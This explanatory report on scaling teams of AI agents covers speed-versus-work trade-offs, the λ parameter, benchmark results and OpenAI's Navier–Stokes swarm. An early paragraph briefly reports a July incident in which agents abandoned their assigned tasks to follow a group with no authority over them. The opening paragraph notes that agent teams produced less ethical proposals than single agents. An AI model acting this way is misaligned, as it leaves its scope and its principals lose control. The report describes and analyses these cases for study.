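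The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. One team was flat, with eleven agents exchanging private messages over several rounds. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower for ethics than a single agent's, under both neutral and business-first prompts. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's. For most of the newer models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller on this task.

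Agents can also assign ownership of tasks too small to need it. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a settlement in the video game. The colony never thrived, and four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

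The Claude coders and the agents in the July incident failed in nearly opposite ways. The coders kept so closely to their own pieces that nobody looked after the whole, while OpenAI's agents abandoned their assigned tasks to serve a group that had no right to direct them. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task and permissions. If that training rewards only staying in scope, it could encourage the narrow focus that hurt the coders. The safety lead did well because the team's manager had given it permission to go beyond its own module.

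## Do more agents give better answers or only faster ones?

A team of agents can beat a single agent just by doing more work. Ten agents working for two hours do 20 agent-hours of work, compared with two for a single agent. Whether the team gives better answers or only faster ones depends on how much time and computation the single agent gets.

| Comparison | What one agent gets, against ten agents with two hours | What a win for the team shows |
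|---|---|---|
| Equal elapsed time | 2 hours | The team gets further before the deadline |
| Equal total work | 20 hours, or the same number of tokens | The team makes better use of the work |
| No time limit | As long as it keeps improving | The team reaches results that one agent doesn't |

Developers can also run ten agents separately and keep the best result. This takes the same elapsed time and number of agents as a team of ten, so comparing the two isolates the effect of communication.

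Published claims often mix these comparisons. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites the gain from Anthropic's multi-agent research system as evidence that parallel work helps with harder tasks, but some of that gain may come from the extra tokens such systems use.

### Results under a deadline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of up to 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, results improved most between one agent and ten, and larger teams added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

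*RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control groups of robot arms through cameras, compares a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent with three kinds of team. Within six hours per task, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14. With up to 24 hours, all four systems completed between 27 and 29, so the teams' advantage was mainly speed. On tasks that both a team and the single agent finished, the team was typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast but used more tokens.

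### The price of speed

Economists describe this trade-off with the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, which measures how well a task divides among many workers. If *N* agents work *N*^λ times as fast as one, a λ of 1 means ten agents are ten times as fast, and a λ of 0 means the extra nine add no speed. The total work is the number of agents multiplied by the time they take, so it grows as *N*^(1 − λ).

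Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is close to economists' estimates for teams of people.

| λ | Speed of 10 agents | Speed of 100 agents | Total work by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 15.8 times | 6.3 times |
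| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 25.1 times | 4.0 times |

At 0.6, a hundred agents finish about 16 times as fast as one and do about six times as much work in total. Kimi K2.5's swarm reached its target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, the speedup the formula gives for roughly 6 to 12 agents.

The formula also fits the pattern in the Opus 5.5 results. If λ were 0.6 for Claude as well, 30 agents would need about four hours to match what 100 agents do in two hours, and ten would need about eight.

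But the formula assumes that one agent would finish eventually, so it doesn't cover tasks on which a single agent gets stuck for good. It also doesn't measure how much harder a problem a larger team can solve. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam treats speed and problem difficulty as separate questions, and expects adding agents to help much less with difficulty. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows logarithmically, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams points to logarithmic gains or worse on hard problems. Benchmark scores may exaggerate how quickly the gains shrink, because a score levels off near its maximum even if the team is still getting faster.

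### One agent with the team's budget

The simplest way to test whether a team of agents does more than save time is to give one agent the same total budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran this test on a machine-learning task, classifying the nodes of a network. Each option below uses 12 agent-hours.

| Use of 12 agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
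| Two agents working as a team for 6 hours | 57.4 |
| Two separate agents for 6 hours, keeping the better result | 57.6 |

The team beat the single agent, but so did two agents that never communicated. The single agent reached 52.0 after six hours and gained only 0.7 points in the next six, so a second attempt helped far more than a longer one. With larger budgets, the best of several two-agent teams scored higher than the best of many separate agents, by 75.5 to 71.4 at 120 agent-hours. That lead is based on ten team runs, and in a statistical model fitted to the same data, the separate agents come out slightly ahead.

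Other experiments found no advantage. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with fixed roles on simulated household tasks. The team did no better than one agent when both used the same number of model calls, and it tied the single agent at 73.9% when it used two to three times as much computation.

Whether more agents give better answers depends heavily on the kind of task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that adding agents could bring large gains on work that divides into parallel parts but could lower scores on sequential work. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) tested an almost ideal case for a team, routing robots around two floors of a building. Robots on different floors can't collide, so each agent needed to see only its own floor. A team of six met the targets for both floors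 in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for a single agent that saw everything, and the team's median time was about ten minutes shorter.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a lead agent with four or five workers outscored a solo agent on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, but the teams cost more and took longer. The gains were largest on the easier tasks.

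### Teams that share discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, provides the strongest evidence that communication between agents can improve the answer itself. It compares teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

All agents in a team get the same task and instructions. They form a small peer swarm, with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent starts by claiming a numbered slot and declaring an approach that differs from the others'. As it works, it posts its findings and measured scores to a shared log, in enough detail for the others to reproduce them. An agent may adopt another's approach only if the results are clearly better, and it should keep at least one variation of its own.

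Three kinds of task were used to test this:

- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 25 public grid games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules by playing, with a limit on its actions at each level.
- In polyomino packing, an agent writes a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill.
- In classifier compression, an agent makes the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

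| Task and model | Limit per agent | Separate agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Actions per level | 1.4% of games solved, best of 3 | 4.6%, team of 3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Actions per level | 2.2%, best of 5 | 8.0%, team of 5 |
| Packing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 0.883, best of 60 runs | 0.945, best of 20 teams of 3 |
| Packing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.891, best of 12 runs | 0.910, best of 2 teams of 4 |
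| Packing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893, best of 12 runs | 0.922, best of 2 teams of 4 |
| Compression, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes, best of 4 | 1,957 bytes, team of 4 |

Matching the team of five on ARC-AGI-3 would take 33 separate agents. But two games account for about four-fifths of the team's successes. On one of them, LP85, a single agent failed all 64 attempts, while the team succeeded in 65% of its attempts.

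Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of actions on LP85 and another game, SB26, to match the whole team's budget. The single agent never finished either game, while the team finished SB26 in 15% of its attempts. The researchers had picked these two games because communication helped on them, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

The packing results come closest to a comparison without a time limit. In the 72-hour tests, the separate agents had up to 864 agent-hours and the teams at most 576, yet the separate agents levelled off at lower scores. But this compares only the best runs, and luck matters a lot when there are only two teams. The best three-hour team scored 0.945, well above either of the best scores from the longer team runs. The compression result is more striking because the team also beat the best known human solution, at 2,461 bytes, which none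 of the separate agents did.

Teams did badly when time or computation was short. Five agents sharing one agent's normal action budget did worse than one agent on LP85 and SB26. In the compression task, the team trailed for about the first hour. By the end of the ARC-AGI-3 runs, teams had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to solve the same number of games.

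### Why sharing can help

The best packing run shows how a team can keep improving when each member alone would stall. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the box's walls, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

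Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A would take one hour on the first and nine on the second, while agent B would take eight and two. Working separately, each needs ten hours. If they share progress, A finishes the first step after one hour and B finishes the second two hours later, so the team needs three hours, or six agent-hours counting both agents. Sharing progress saves time because each step takes only as long as the quickest agent needs, so no single agent has to be quick at every step.

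The average case is less dramatic. In the model that Park and colleagues use to explain this, a search's chance of succeeding in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already run. If a step takes one agent ten hours on average, five agents who share progress take two hours, so the total is still ten agent-hours and λ, in Ord's terms, is 1. One agent given five times as long would do just as well, so the model explains why teams beat separate attempts but not why the team beat the single agent with five times the actions. The most likely reason is that a single agent settles into one approach and stops making progress, as the agent in the 12-hour test seems to have done.

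In the model, one way λ could fall below 1 is if agents copy each other. If ten agents copy each other so much that they amount to four independent searches, they work only four times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

Sharing also depends on agents knowing which discoveries are worth copying. In all three tasks, the agents could check their progress as they went. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the official grader runs only at the end, teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, while two separate agents solved 62.4% between them. The gap is small, there were few trials, and the separate agents had an advantage because the grader picked the better of their two results.

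Anthropic's work on software security is less clear-cut. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. According to Park and colleagues' summary, the team found more vulnerabilities than separate agents but also used more tokens and searched more widely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team and the separate agents used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability within the area both had searched, so there is little sign that the team worked more efficiently.

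### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest swarm known to have produced a major result solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

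OpenAI's staff guided the work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, for the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of its model partway through.

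The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

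None of this shows that the problem needed many agents. OpenAI's Noam Brown said he would give the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit, because the company had trained a very powerful model. He had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI hadn't tried a smaller run because such runs are so expensive.

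With a λ of 0.6, 1,000 agents would have needed about two weeks, and one agent about two and a half years. Across Ord's full range, one agent would have needed between one year and more than six. These numbers are rough because Ord's estimate is for a different model and nobody has measured λ for a swarm of this size. They also assume that a single agent could keep making progress for years. If it couldn't, both the model and the swarm were necessary, and dividing the credit into percentages wouldn't mean much. A useful test would run groups of 100 and 1,000 agents for longer, using the same model, problem and prompts.

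### Did any of these teams learn to delegate?

Most of this evidence isn't about learned delegation. Park and colleagues used a prompt to tell released models how to cooperate. OpenAI trains some of its models among other agents, so the Navier–Stokes model may have learned to work in a group, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the proof whether the model did. Anthropic has also been working on multi-agent systems, but that doesn't establish that it trained Opus 5.5 to delegate.

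*Avalon-M1* (2026) is an exception because it uses reinforcement learning with collective rewards. Each team has a "CEO" agent that can hire others. The paper tested four hiring limits on 49 tasks from EdgeBench, which contains research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. The best team overtook a single agent after about 0.4 hours, but the final differences were small. The team with eight hires kept pace with the single agent throughout and finished just below it. Training for teamwork therefore didn't make a larger team better on these tasks.

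### What a reward for speed would teach

Suppose a reward counts both waiting time and computation. If an hour of waiting costs *a* and an hour of one agent's work costs *b*, the cost of a task that takes one agent an hour is

*a* · *N*^(−λ) + *b* · *N*^(1 − λ),

which is lowest when *N* = λ / (1 − λ) × *a* / *b*. If waiting costs ten times as much as an agent's work and λ is 0.6, the best team has 15 agents. With a λ of 0.5 it has 10, and with 0.7 it has 23.

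If the reward ignores computation, *b* is zero and the best number of agents is the most the harness allows. Kimi K2.5's published reward ignores computation, while the cost reward in *E³-Orch* accounts for it.

A time limit can have the same effect as a reward for speed. If developers trained a model on tasks like those in *RoboTeam* with a six-hour limit and rewarded only success, delegation would get much more reward than working alone, since teams finished 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent 14. With a 24-hour limit, the two would get nearly the same reward. The model could therefore learn to start a team for every task under the shorter limit but would have little reason to under the longer one.

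A very short time limit could instead discourage cooperation. The compression team needed about an hour to catch up with the separate agents, so a reward based on the first 30 minutes would have favoured agents that worked separately.

Pressure for speed could also make agents abandon weaker approaches too soon. Late in the compression run, one agent had a design of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. Dropping the design would have been the quickest way to catch up. Instead, the agent combined part of it with another agent's work and reached 1,959 bytes. A small change by that other agent then reduced the final size to 1,957.
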